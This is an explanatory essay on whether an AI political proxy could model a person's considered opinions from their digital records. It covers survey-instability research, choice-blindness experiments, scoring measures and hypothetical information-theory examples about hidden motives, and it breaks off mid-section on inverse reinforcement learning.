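# Whether an AI proxy can model a person's considered political opinions from their digital records

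## What an AI political proxy is and how its faithfulness is measured

An AI political proxy is an AI system that states opinions, makes choices or votes on behalf of one person, its owner. Most designs learn the owner's views from some mix of self-reports (answers people give about themselves in surveys or interviews) and digital traces (records left by daily life, such as emails, purchases, location points and clinic visits). A proxy differs from an AI politician, which is a single system meant to take in the views of a whole electorate, and from an AI mediator, which drafts compromises for people who are all still taking part. A few working versions exist. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then join group deliberations while the users are away.

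A proxy is faithful to the extent that its answers match its owner's. Matching them is hard because digital records omit so much. Someone may have left a career for a reason they never wrote down, or kept secret a relationship that changed how they think about marriage law. These are hidden facts, meaning facts about a person's life that none of their records state. The proxy has to infer a hidden fact or answer without knowing it.

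### The proposals

César Hidalgo, a Chilean physicist then at MIT, proposed the idea in a 2018 TED talk under the name augmented democracy. He was responding to the limits of citizens' attention. The House of Representatives in the 114th US Congress considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, far more than any citizen could read and vote on. He suggested giving each citizen a software agent, or "digital twin", that would read each bill and predict how that citizen would vote. Citizens would train their agents on their reading habits, social media accounts and psychological tests, and pick a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. They could then let the agent decide on its own, have it ask before every decision, or choose something in between.

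*Augmented Democracy*, the website that accompanies Hidalgo's talk, divides the training data into active and passive. Active data are questionnaires and, which he considers more important, the owner's corrections when the twin predicts wrongly. Passive data are what people already generate, such as records of which newspaper they read online and what they buy. Hidalgo wanted the first trials to be unofficial and non-binding, and thought the technology of the time could not yet produce competent twins.

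In May 2019 the Australian academics Mortimer and Mols, in *Would you let an AI vote for you?*, imagined a tool that would ask the voter nothing. It would read browsing history, shopping habits, location data and social media activity, then produce a personalised how-to-vote card. (Australian parties issue these cards to show supporters how to rank the candidates.) They proposed this because online voting questionnaires make sense mainly to people who already follow politics. They knew of no such tool. They also thought it might change the mind of someone who had always backed the same party, which is a different aim from Hidalgo's. If the tool tells a lifelong party loyalist to vote otherwise, it is either wrong about that person or right about something the person has not yet worked out, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

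Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, extended the idea to a "democratic swarm", in which every citizen's agent votes on every legislative proposal and each owner decides how much freedom to give it. (Lavi credits the 2018 idea to Gudiño, but Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, credits Hidalgo.) Lavi compares the agent more to a hired lawyer than to a clone, because it serves the client's interests and preferences but brings outside expertise. Lavi assumes that engineers will have solved hallucination, bias and error by the time the swarm exists, so the paper offers no test of whether an agent votes as its owner would.

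In the 2023 essay *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the AI researcher Tantum Collins imagined a similar system, a phone that knows its owner's views and continually votes in their name, but conceded that this was still science fiction. By October 2025, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders thought it was "quickly becoming technically feasible". Their AI Frontiers essay, *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), adds a rule for when the proxy should consult its owner. If the owner's past votes and conversations clearly settle a question, it need not ask. If they don't, it asks clarifying questions. It can also show the owner its guess and take the correction, so that the owner learns how reliable it is and the system learns how often it has to ask. This is the most careful of the proposals, but it depends on the system's estimate of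 its own uncertainty, because a proxy that is confident and wrong will not ask.

### What AI assistants can reach in late 2026

Mortimer and Mols had to imagine a program with access to someone's digital footprint. Ordinary consumer assistants can now read much of it if the user agrees. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, announced in January that Google's assistant Gemini could connect to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* also lists Calendar, Drive, Chat, Contacts, Maps, Shopping, Flights and Google Wallet, which includes payment methods and information from linked financial accounts. Google says users can ask, for example, what they searched for last month. In November Google began connecting Wallet to AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, so that it could use context from people's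 spending.

For Gemini, Google uses Photos data to infer a user's interests, their relationships to the people in the pictures and the places they have been, partly by matching the user's face with locations and timestamps. Google warns that the shared data may include information about race, religion and health.

Adults in the United States can connect Apple Health and medical records from hospital systems to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). This gives the assistant access to their medications, lab results, recent visits, sleep and activity, though by default it asks permission before using this data. The Japanese site 男子ハック, citing OpenAI's release notes, reported in *ChatGPT、複数のGoogleアカウントを同時接続可能に* (2026) that paying users can search several Gmail inboxes, work and personal, in one conversation. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that American subscribers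 to the Pro plan could link their bank accounts and have ChatGPT analyse their transactions.

The access has gaps. Google excludes Timeline, the Maps log of where a phone has been, though Gemini still gets location information from the device, its internet address and the user's content. Google's list does not include general web browsing or social networks other than YouTube. OpenAI cautions that medical records may be incomplete or out of date and, for example, still list a drug the patient has stopped taking. Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos* reported that Google does not offer the in-car version in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. Both companies present these connections as help with things like itineraries, spending and lab results, so using them to model someone's politics would take a further step.

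### What the proxy should be faithful to

Even with all of a person's records, a designer has to decide what the proxy should predict. The easiest target is party leaning, which takes very little data to predict, often just one question about left and right. Gudiño-Rosero describes parties as bundles of proposals that save voters effort but may not fit any one voter well. Predicting only party leaning defeats the purpose of a proxy, since Hidalgo pitched the idea to people whose views are libertarian on some issues, conservative on others and progressive on the rest.

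A more demanding target is the answer the owner would give today if asked. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) aimed at this target. The data came from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models tended to do better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that a left-wing volunteer always picks Lula's proposal and a right-wing one always picks Bolsonaro's. Today's answer is a convenient target because anyone can check a prediction by asking the owner.

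The hardest target is the owner's considered opinion, which the philosopher John Rawls helps to define. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he used the term "considered judgments" for judgments people make when their sense of justice is least likely to be distorted. He excluded those they make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Rawls was writing about justice in particular, and he thought people might revise even their considered judgments after comparing them with general principles.

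Rawls's conditions mostly concern a person's state of mind. The political scientist James Fishkin added information and argument as conditions. In his deliberative polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together in moderated small groups, let them question experts who disagree, and then repeat the survey. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had a proper chance to look into the matter. A considered opinion, then, is the view a person holds after learning the relevant facts, hearing the main arguments and thinking them over.

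Most people have never gone through anything like this on most questions, so their records contain no considered opinion for a proxy to copy. For example, a tenant might support a rent freeze today without ever having read about its effects on housebuilding. A proxy that models the tenant's current opinion would vote for the freeze, but one that models their considered opinion has to predict what they would conclude after reading about those effects. They might still support the freeze, or they might oppose it.

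This revives an old dispute about human representatives. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes a delegate as a mouthpiece for constituents and a trustee as someone who follows their own understanding of the best action, the model Edmund Burke defended to the electors of Bristol in 1774. A proxy for considered opinion falls between the two, because it may depart from what its owner says now, but only towards what the owner would say on reflection. An outside observer would find it very hard to distinguish from a trustee. When it votes against its owner's stated view, it may have modelled the owner's reflection correctly, or it may be reproducing opinions from its own training. Researchers can test this by recording the proxy's prediction before the owner deliberates and comparing it with the owner's eventual view, but this costs far more than a survey.

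Schneier and Sanders argue in AI Frontiers that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so an AI cannot simply find them ready-made. They worry that owners might start to believe the AI's version of their preferences. That would harm democracy and also distort measurement, because owners who adopt the proxy's answers will agree with it more even if it has not improved. A fair test therefore has to collect the owner's answer before showing them the proxy's.

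### Scoring a proxy

Low and colleagues cite a 2025 definition by Jarrett and co-authors, under which an agent represents someone faithfully if it reaches the same collective outcome that the person would have reached by taking part. This is a meaningful test in a committee of five, but it is nearly useless in a national vote. A single ballot almost never changes the result, so a proxy could misstate its owner's views on every question and still pass. Comparing the proxy's individual answers with the person's own avoids this problem.

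Suppose a voter, Ruth, answers 100 yes-or-no questions about policy. Her proxy, which has not seen the answers, predicts 73 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 73%. That figure means little without two others. The first is the baseline, the accuracy of a predictor that knows nothing about Ruth. Giving the population's most common answer to each question gets 59 right. The second is test-retest agreement. When Ruth takes the same survey two weeks later, she repeats only 80 of her answers, and it seems harsh to mark a proxy down for not matching her more often than she matches herself.

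There are two usual ways of combining these numbers. Dividing the proxy's accuracy by Ruth's self-consistency gives

73 / 80 ≈ 91%.

Measuring how much of the distance from the baseline to her self-consistency the proxy covers gives

(73 − 59) / (80 − 59) = 14 / 21 ≈ 67%.

Both are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The 91% is flawed because it gives the proxy credit for knowledge of the public in general. The table adds another predictor to the example, a rule that always gives the position of Ruth's party.

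| Predictor | Correct out of 100 | Relative to Ruth's self-consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59 | 74% | 0% |
| Position of Ruth's party | 68 | 85% | 43% |
| Ruth's proxy | 73 | 91% | 67% |
| Ruth, two weeks later | 80 | 100% | 100% |

A predictor with no information about Ruth already scores 74% on the first measure. The proxy scores 14 points above this baseline, but knowing only which party she supports is enough to gain 9 of those points. Measured against the party rule instead, the proxy closes 5 of the remaining 12 points, or 42%. This figure is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to hand over their emails and bank statements, since they could just tell the system their party.

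A proxy can also score higher than a person's self-consistency. Suppose Ruth has a settled answer to every question but slips at random about 11% of the time. Her answers in two surveys then agree when she gives the settled answer both times or slips both times, which happens in 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 80% of cases. A proxy that always gave her settled answers would match about 89 of her 100 answers on any one day, nine more than she would match herself in a second survey. On that assumption, her actual proxy, which matched 73, has achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over the baseline (14 points out of roughly 30). Real inconsistency is surely messier than random slips, but a score above 100% of self-consistency would not by itself be a sign of error.

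Consistency also doesn't show that an opinion is considered, since Ruth could repeat the same prejudice for twenty years. Every figure in the table is about the answer she would give today. Scoring a proxy on her considered opinions would require using the answers she gives after deliberation as the answer key, then recalculating the baseline and the retest figure.

Unlike the scores so far, which cover one owner's answers to many questions, correlation across people covers many owners' answers to one question. It measures how well the predictions rank those people in the order of their real answers. For example, 1,000 people might rate their support for a fuel tax from 0 to 10, each with a proxy that predicts their rating. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise exactly in step with the real ratings, and around 0 if they carry no information about who supports the tax more.

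A high correlation is harder to achieve than high accuracy because the proxies have to detect how their owners differ from one another, and knowing what the public thinks doesn't help with that. If 90% of people want stricter rules on drinking water, proxies that answer yes for everybody are 90% accurate, but they miss every dissenter and produce no ranking of owners. Knowing each owner's party can still raise the correlation. A system that puts every left-wing owner at 7 on the fuel tax and every right-wing owner at 3 may get a respectable correlation using no other information about them. Computing the correlation separately among supporters of each party removes this advantage.

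Correlation also misses some errors, such as one that shifts every score by the same amount. If every proxy scores its owner exactly two points too high on the fuel tax, the proxies still rank their owners correctly and the correlation is 1. But a proxy whose owner's true score is 4 reports 6, so it votes the wrong way in a yes-or-no vote with the cutoff at 5.

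## Whether people have settled opinions to model

Scoring a proxy against its owner's answers assumes that the owner has an opinion and that the answers reflect it. Political scientists have doubted this since the 1960s, because people who answer the same question twice often give different answers. They still disagree about why, and the reason affects how much a proxy could predict.

### Why answers change between surveys

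In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions roughly every two years over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 chose the same side from one round to the next, when 10 would have done so by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy.

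Gradual changes of mind could not explain this. If people's views had been drifting, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but the 1956 answers did just as well. Converse concluded that some people held a perfectly stable opinion and nearly everyone else answered at random. This "black and white" model fitted the answers to his most abstract question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, almost perfectly. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had genuinely changed their minds.

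If a share *s* of people have a settled opinion and the rest flip coins, the share who repeat their answer is

s + (1 − s) / 2.

For this to equal 13 in 20, or 65%, *s* must be 30%. A proxy could then be right about the 30% with settled opinions and half of the others, so its accuracy could never exceed 65%. It would also struggle to use past answers to tell the two groups apart. Out of 100 people, the 30 with settled opinions would give the same answer three times in a row, but so would a quarter of the 70 who guess, or 17.5 on average. More than a third of the people with three matching answers (17.5 out of 47.5) would therefore be guessing.

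Converse found a better way to identify people with real opinions by searching the open-ended parts of the interviews for respondents who had brought up a subject, such as race, without prompting. Their answers on that subject were nearly as stable as party loyalties. Different people cared about different subjects, and few cared about all of them. Emails and reading histories might therefore help show which subjects their owner has views on, and a proxy could decline to guess about the rest.

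Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, applied a different model to Converse's findings, one that separated each person's underlying attitude from the error introduced by vague questions and response options. He attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to this vagueness. Converse had estimated that 18 congressmen in 20 would repeat their positions, which made the public look inconsistent by comparison. Achen pointed out that Converse had needed to revise the questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simplistic wording made them so hard to answer. He also found only slight differences in how well various kinds of people understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public divided into people with firm opinions and people with none.

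If Achen is right, most people are like Ruth, who has settled answers but sometimes slips at random. Two surveys will then agree 65% of the time if each answer matches the settled one about 77% of the time. A proxy that knew the settled answers would score about 77%, compared with at most 65% under Converse's model, even though the survey data are identical. If the population is a mixture of the two kinds of people, the limit is somewhere in between. Collecting a lot of imperfect evidence about a person also makes more sense if Achen is right, since the errors should average out. On Converse's account, most people have no settled opinion on most questions, so more evidence would not reveal one.

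Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, thought both accounts were incomplete, because Converse never said what it means to have a real attitude and Achen's followers never explained where all the error comes from. They drew on interviews by the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild. One of her subjects, Vincent Sartori, could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people were undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. He had many opinions, and his answer depended on which ones he was thinking about.

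Zaller and Feldman measured how common this was in a national telephone survey about living standards, aid to Black Americans and government services. They interviewed 457 people, and 360 of them again about a month later. Half the sample was asked what came to mind before answering each question, and the other half was asked after answering what had been on their minds. Almost everyone in the first group had something relevant to say. About 40% of people gave reasons on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did over the two interviews.

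Zaller turned this into a general theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have a fixed attitude on a specific issue. They have a mix of "considerations", reasons that might lead them to decide it one way or the other, and they answer a survey question by averaging the ones that come to mind most easily.

For example, a voter might have six reasons to support a rent freeze and four to oppose it. If only one reason, chosen at random, comes to mind each time she is asked, she supports the freeze 60% of the time and gives matching answers in two surveys 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). In Converse's data she would look like someone answering at random. But if all ten reasons came to mind together and she gave them equal weight, she would support the freeze every time.

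This account is the most promising for a proxy meant to model considered opinions, because the proxy can learn its owner's reasons as well as their past answers, then work out which opinion those reasons support together. But it could get the owner's opinion wrong if the records leave out a reason. Zaller later qualified the theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012). He kept the model but thought his earlier book had understated the force of opinions that political elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey.

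Recent experiments cast doubt on parts of all these accounts. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Respondents had no time to learn anything new and seem not to have noticed the repetition, since none of 9,472 people mentioned it in earlier research with this design. On average across 53 surveys, 23% changed their answer. Improving the wording of four established questions made no significant difference, which counts against Achen. Asking the same introductory question both times, to bring the same considerations to mind, did not help either. This is weaker evidence against Zaller, because considerations can come to mind for reasons unrelated to the previous question.

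Jenke and King think people are partly random by nature. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, gave them no other information, and had them vote for four offices. Choosing A every time is the best strategy, but 45% of people mixed their votes. Across eight such experiments, the figure ranged from 45% to 66%.

One explanation is probability matching, in which someone who is 70% sure that an option is better picks it only 70% of the time. That person gets the better option in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, but would get it in 70% by always following the stronger belief. A proxy that knew the belief and always acted on it would therefore serve its owner better than the owner's own choices do, but it would be counted wrong 30% of the time if tested against those choices. The choices studied were low-stakes and the researchers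 supplied the odds, so people may well be less random about things they care about.

### Whether people recognise their own answers

Hidalgo wanted owners to train their digital twins by correcting them, and Schneier and Sanders proposed something similar. Both proposals depend on owners noticing when a proxy gets their views wrong.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether people notice when their survey answers have been altered. They recruited volunteers in Malmö and Lund during the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 general election and analysed results for 160 of them. Each person marked their voting intention on a line between the left and right coalitions, then rated their agreement with 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased". For 113 people, the experimenter secretly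 filled in a second set of answers favouring the other side and used sleight of hand to stick them over the originals. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person, by about 36 points on a 100-point scale. The other 47 kept their own answers.

The experimenter then asked participants to explain some of their answers. They corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, assuming they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected a trick. Participants often gave knowledgeable arguments for positions they had rejected minutes earlier. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% accepted a total that put them in the opposite camp. Those who rated themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better at noticing the changes.

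Voting intentions also shifted, by an average of 15.9 points out of 100 towards the false total, compared with 1.7 points towards the real total in the control group. Hall and colleagues report that 48% of the manipulated group were willing to consider changing coalition, but this figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Another 10% switched sides, 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6% went from undecided to supporting one. So 29% stopped supporting their original coalition, at least for the few minutes before the researchers explained the trick.

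Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and found no such effect on votes. In face-to-face interviews with 56 people in Buenos Aires, participants detected 40% of the alterations, and nobody who had favoured a candidate changed their mind. In an online version, which 3,106 people completed, participants detected 45% of the alterations. The website then told them that a complex algorithm had found them closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Only 5% of the manipulated group changed their voting intention, not significantly different from the 3.9% in the control group. The website's message was similar to a proxy telling a loyal supporter to vote for the other side.

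The two countries' results are compatible if voters are more attached to a party or candidate than to particular policies, as Converse's figures suggest. In Sweden, about half of the voters whose voting intention did not change cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

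An owner's approval is therefore weak evidence that a proxy has guessed their policy views correctly. The experiments probably exaggerate the problem, because participants thought the answers were their own, and people may be more suspicious of a position they know software wrote. Rieznik and colleagues also found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they failed to detect the change. A proxy could ask owners how sure they are of each view it attributes to them, and treat low confidence as a sign that the attribution may be wrong.

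### How information and discussion change opinions

None of these experiments gave people a chance to study an issue, but James Fishkin and his colleagues did in September 2019, with a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions without attending. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and colleagues reported large changes among the participants, mostly towards the other party's position. For example, Republicans became less restrictive on immigration, and Democrats became less supportive of some ambitious spending proposals. Participants also came to dislike the other party less.

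Discussion moved people away from the positions typical of their party, so a proxy that relies heavily on party could predict their current opinions well and their considered opinions badly, especially where the parties are furthest apart.

Researchers can also learn little about individuals from group results. If 20 people move from support to opposition and 20 move the other way, the average stays the same even though 40 people changed their answers. Some of them would have changed their answers anyway, as 23% did within minutes in Jenke and King's surveys. Researchers can use a control group to subtract this noise from an average, but not to identify which participants changed their minds for a reason. To score proxies on individual changes, they would have to question each person several times before and after the event.

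Statistical estimates of informed opinion avoid the cost of a long weekend. Larry Bartels, in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), compared actual votes in American presidential elections with the votes he estimated a fully informed electorate would have cast. Scott Althaus applied the same approach to opinions on policy in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). In simplified form, the analyst fits an equation to survey data:

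support = a + b × traits + information × (c + d × traits)

Here "traits" are things like age, sex, income and education, and "information" measures how much a person knows about politics. The last term lets the effect of information vary with a person's traits. The analyst then keeps everyone's traits as they are, raises their information to the maximum and recalculates their support.

Suppose 30% of poorly informed young mothers on low incomes support a childcare scheme, but 50% of well-informed ones do. The method predicts that support in the first group would rise to 50% if they learned more. This assumes that the two groups differ only in what they know. But a woman may have read up on childcare policy because she once had to give up a job she loved to look after a child. The same reading might not change the view of a neighbour who has never wanted to work outside the home. The survey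 records neither fact, so the method's estimate of the effect of information includes the effect of such differences between their lives.

Information is also an imperfect stand-in for reflection. Bartels used interviewers' impressions of how well informed people were, and Althaus used factual questions, but someone can name every member of the cabinet without having weighed the arguments about childcare. The method also gives the same estimate to everyone with the same traits, so it cannot rank the people within such a group. It is useful for studying how an electorate might change, but a personal proxy needs to distinguish between individuals.

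### Whether language models can predict a change of mind

A language model could in principle use a much richer description of the person, but *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested models with rather thin descriptions. The study used data from 341 participants in an earlier experiment on immigration and on oil and fuel. In each of three rounds, participants rated how far they believed a statement on a scale from 0 to 4, saw what other people thought of it, and could revise their rating. The researchers gave 12 language models each participant's demographic details and scores on a short personality test, and had the models follow the same steps in that person's place.

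The models predicted people's ratings poorly. The best correlation between a model's first ratings and the real ones was 0.31, and the changes they predicted correlated only weakly with those people made. People also changed their ratings less than the models did. Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between how far a participant started from the others' average rating and how far they then moved towards it. This correlation was about 0.32 for humans and higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight. Larger models were not reliably better.

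The test was harder than the one a real proxy would face. Each model started from its own estimate of the person's first rating, so a model that estimated 1 when the person had said 3 predicted the change from the wrong starting point. A real proxy's owner could supply the first answer. The models had no record of the participants' previous opinions or their reasons for them, and all 12 were open models that the researchers could run on university equipment. The results are a good reason to distrust simulations built from a few demographic facts and personality scores, but they are much weaker evidence about what a leading model could do with years of someone's correspondence.

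The experiment also measured something narrower than considered opinion. Participants judged whether statements were true, and two-thirds of the statements were false. Between the two ratings, they saw the views of a few other people but had no balanced briefing and no experts to question. Still, the tendency to conform would be a serious fault in a proxy, because it would lead the proxy to overestimate how much a discussion would change its owner's views. Future tests should also compare the models with a rule that predicts no change for anyone. If most people keep their original view, this rule will be accurate without using any information about them.

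### Whether anyone can predict an opinion that does not exist yet

A more basic objection would remain even if models improved. The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people do not normally find out what they believe by studying themselves. If someone asks a tenant whether she believes a rent freeze would help, she thinks about rents and landlords rather than looking through her past remarks for clues. She makes up her mind by thinking about the question, and the conclusion is her belief because she has reached it. On this view, someone who has never considered a rent freeze has no considered opinion of it.

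Schneier and Sanders make a political version of this argument when they say that debate forms people's preferences. In AI Frontiers, they connect this point with Aristotle's idea of democracy as a form of self-actualisation, and they fear that citizens would lose the ability to argue if proxies did all the arguing for them.

Moran's point rules out reading off a considered opinion as if it were already stored somewhere, but a prediction can be correct about something that does not exist yet. A clerk who has worked for a judge for ten years may know how she will rule before the hearing starts, even though only the judge has the authority to decide the case. In the same way, a proxy might correctly predict what the tenant would conclude without having the authority to conclude it for her.

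This answer works only if her conclusion is reasonably predictable. On Zaller's account, her conclusion may depend on which reasons the briefing materials bring to mind, and in a deliberative poll it may also depend on who else is in her group. Suppose the tenant would oppose the freeze after 70 out of 100 equally fair discussions and support it after the other 30. She then has no single considered opinion for the proxy to find, and its most accurate prediction would be a 70% chance that she would oppose the freeze. A vote cannot express that probability because it must be either for or against.

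The tenant can authorize a proxy to vote for her, just as shareholders already appoint other people to vote for them. If she instructs it to vote as it predicts she would after reflection, the vote is legitimately hers, even though she has never formed the opinion behind it. Without that instruction, the proxy would not be entitled to vote, even if its prediction were perfect.

The prediction could still be useful if she wants to make up her own mind, but a bare verdict is a poor way to present it. The Swedish experiment suggests that she might accept the verdict as her own and invent reasons for it afterwards. Showing her the arguments that the proxy predicts will change her mind would be better, because she can then consider them and may find that they don't.

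## When a missing motive makes the proxy wrong, in theory

Even when an owner's conclusion is predictable in principle, her records may lack the fact needed to predict it. Many gaps in the records are harmless. For example, a proxy can probably predict its owner's view of fishing quotas equally well whether or not her records show why she moved house.

### When a hidden fact matters

A hidden fact harms the proxy only if it bears on the opinion and the records do not already carry its effect. Information theory has a measure for this, called conditional mutual information:

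I(opinion; hidden fact | records) = H(opinion | records) − H(opinion | records, hidden fact)

The vertical bar means "given". H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. H(opinion | records) is the uncertainty about the owner's opinion that remains after the best possible reading of her records. H(opinion | records, hidden fact) is the uncertainty that would remain if the reader also learned the hidden fact. The difference is how much the fact would reduce the uncertainty, and if it is zero, the proxy can predict her opinion just as well without the fact.

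The difference is zero if the fact has nothing to do with the opinion, as with the house move. It is also zero, or close to it, if other records show the opinion. If the owner wrote to her member of parliament last month to demand stricter rules for banks, the proxy can infer her view from that message, even if no record shows what led her to it.

A designer can't list the irrelevant facts in advance, because a fact's relevance depends on what else is in the records. Whether a bank made someone redundant probably reveals little about their politics on its own. But among people whose records show that they left a bank, it is a clue to their opinions, because those who weren't made redundant must have had some other reason to go, possibly a moral objection.

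*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) sets a stricter condition for AI copies of people. Anyone who claims a hidden difference matters has to explain how it causes a difference in behaviour. Prediction alone doesn't require a causal explanation. For example, a religious upbringing might have produced both a woman's distaste for banking and her view of regulation, and the distaste would then help predict the view without causing it.

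### The banker who became a teacher

Consider a woman who leaves a bank to teach. Her records show the resignation, the training course and the lower salary, but not her reason. Among people with her records, 20% left out of moral objection to banking, and 90% of those favour stricter bank regulation. The other 80% left for reasons such as boredom or family, and 35% of them favour it. (All these percentages are hypothetical.) The proxy's estimate of the chance that she favours regulation is

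0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 46%.

Its best guess is "against", which is right 54% of the time. If it knew the motive, it would guess "for" for the moral objectors and "against" for everyone else, and its accuracy would be

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 70%.

In bits, knowing the motive reduces the uncertainty from about 0.995 to 0.841, so the conditional mutual information is about 0.15.

The 54% is an average over two groups. The proxy is right for 65% of the people who left for other reasons, but for only 10% of the moral objectors, which is worse than chance.

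If the 35% is changed to 55%, overall support rises to 62% and the best guess is "for" whatever the motive, so accuracy is 62% whether or not the proxy knows the motive. The motive still affects how confident the proxy should be, since the chance of support is 90% for a moral objector and 55% for anyone else. The conditional mutual information is about 0.07 bits, lower than before but not zero. A hidden fact can therefore be informative even when knowing it would not improve accuracy. It could still matter to a proxy that consults its owner when it is unsure, because a 55% chance is a good reason to ask and a 90% chance may not be.

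The most worrying case is when the objectors are rare and the proxy is confident. In every row of the table, 90% of the moral objectors favour regulation. If only 5% of people with these records left on moral grounds, and only 10% of the others favour regulation, the proxy puts support at 14% and guesses "against", which is wrong for most of the objectors.

| Share who left on moral grounds | Support among the others | Proxy's estimate of support | Accuracy without the motive | Accuracy with the motive | Accuracy for moral objectors, without the motive |
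|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 46% | 54% | 70% | 10% |
| 20% | 55% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 90% |
| 5% | 10% | 14% | 86% | 90% | 10% |

Learning everyone's motive would raise the proxy's overall accuracy by only four points, from 86% to 90%, but would raise its accuracy for the moral objectors from 10% to 90%. The proxy would be too confident to ask them. Checking its calibration, one of the tests that Brunet recommends for AI copies, would find no fault, because 14% of the people with these records do favour regulation, just as it predicts.

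A proxy can thus be accurate on average but systematically wrong about people with unusual motives. Its errors about such a person are also likely to recur across issues. If it misses a woman's objection to banking, it may misjudge her views on bankers' bonuses and payday loans too, always in the same direction, whereas random errors would partly cancel out. Auditors would struggle to notice this, because they can compare a proxy's accuracy by sex or age using the records, but to compare it by motive they would have to ask people why they acted as they did.

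The errors don't cancel out across voters either. Out of 1,000 people with the records in the original example, 460 favour regulation, yet all 1,000 proxies would vote against it. If each proxy instead voted "for" with a probability of 46%, the total would be about right, but individual accuracy would fall from 54% to about 50% (0.46² + 0.54²). A system that has to guess at motives may therefore face a choice between representing each person as well as it can and representing the group.

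Testing a proxy on today's opinions could miss this problem. For example, most former bank employees may never have thought about how much capital banks should hold, and support for a higher requirement might be 50% today both among those who left for moral reasons and among those who left for other reasons. After a weekend of briefings and discussion, support might rise to 90% among the moral objectors and fall to 35% among the others. Knowing why someone left would then greatly help a proxy predict their considered opinion, even though it wouldn't help predict their current one.

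### Bits, accuracy and better models

The example gives the motive's value in two ways, as 0.15 bits of mutual information and as 16 points of accuracy. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) works out when each kind of measure is defensible. Under its main requirement, if a woman can reply "against", "for" or "strongly for", and her motive doesn't help distinguish "for" from "strongly for", then treating those two replies as one should not make the motive look more valuable. With three or more possible answers, mutual information is the only measure that meets this requirement, up to scale. With two answers, many measures meet it, including the gain in accuracy. For a yes-or-no vote, then, a designer can reasonably say that the motive was worth 16 points in the first version of the example and nothing in the second.

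A more capable model would not make up for the missing motive. *On Experiments* (2025) derives the well-known rule that processing data cannot add information about the thing of interest. If 46% of people with identical records favour regulation, no program that reads only those records can be right about their views more than 54% of the time.

In practice no two people have exactly the same records, so a proxy has to generalise from people whose records are similar. A better model can do this more accurately. For example, it might detect that bankers who start giving to debt charities a year before resigning tend to be moral objectors. That would be an improvement, but only because the information was already in the records and a weaker model had missed it.

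### Why behaviour alone does not reveal a motive

If the records don't state the motive, the proxy might infer it from what its owner did. This is a case of what computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which goals would explain a person's choices. The method usually assumes that the person chooses well, or at least makes only random mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. They describe a person with two unknowns. The "reward" scores actions and situations by how much the person wants them. The "planner" turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the result:

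planner(reward) = behaviour

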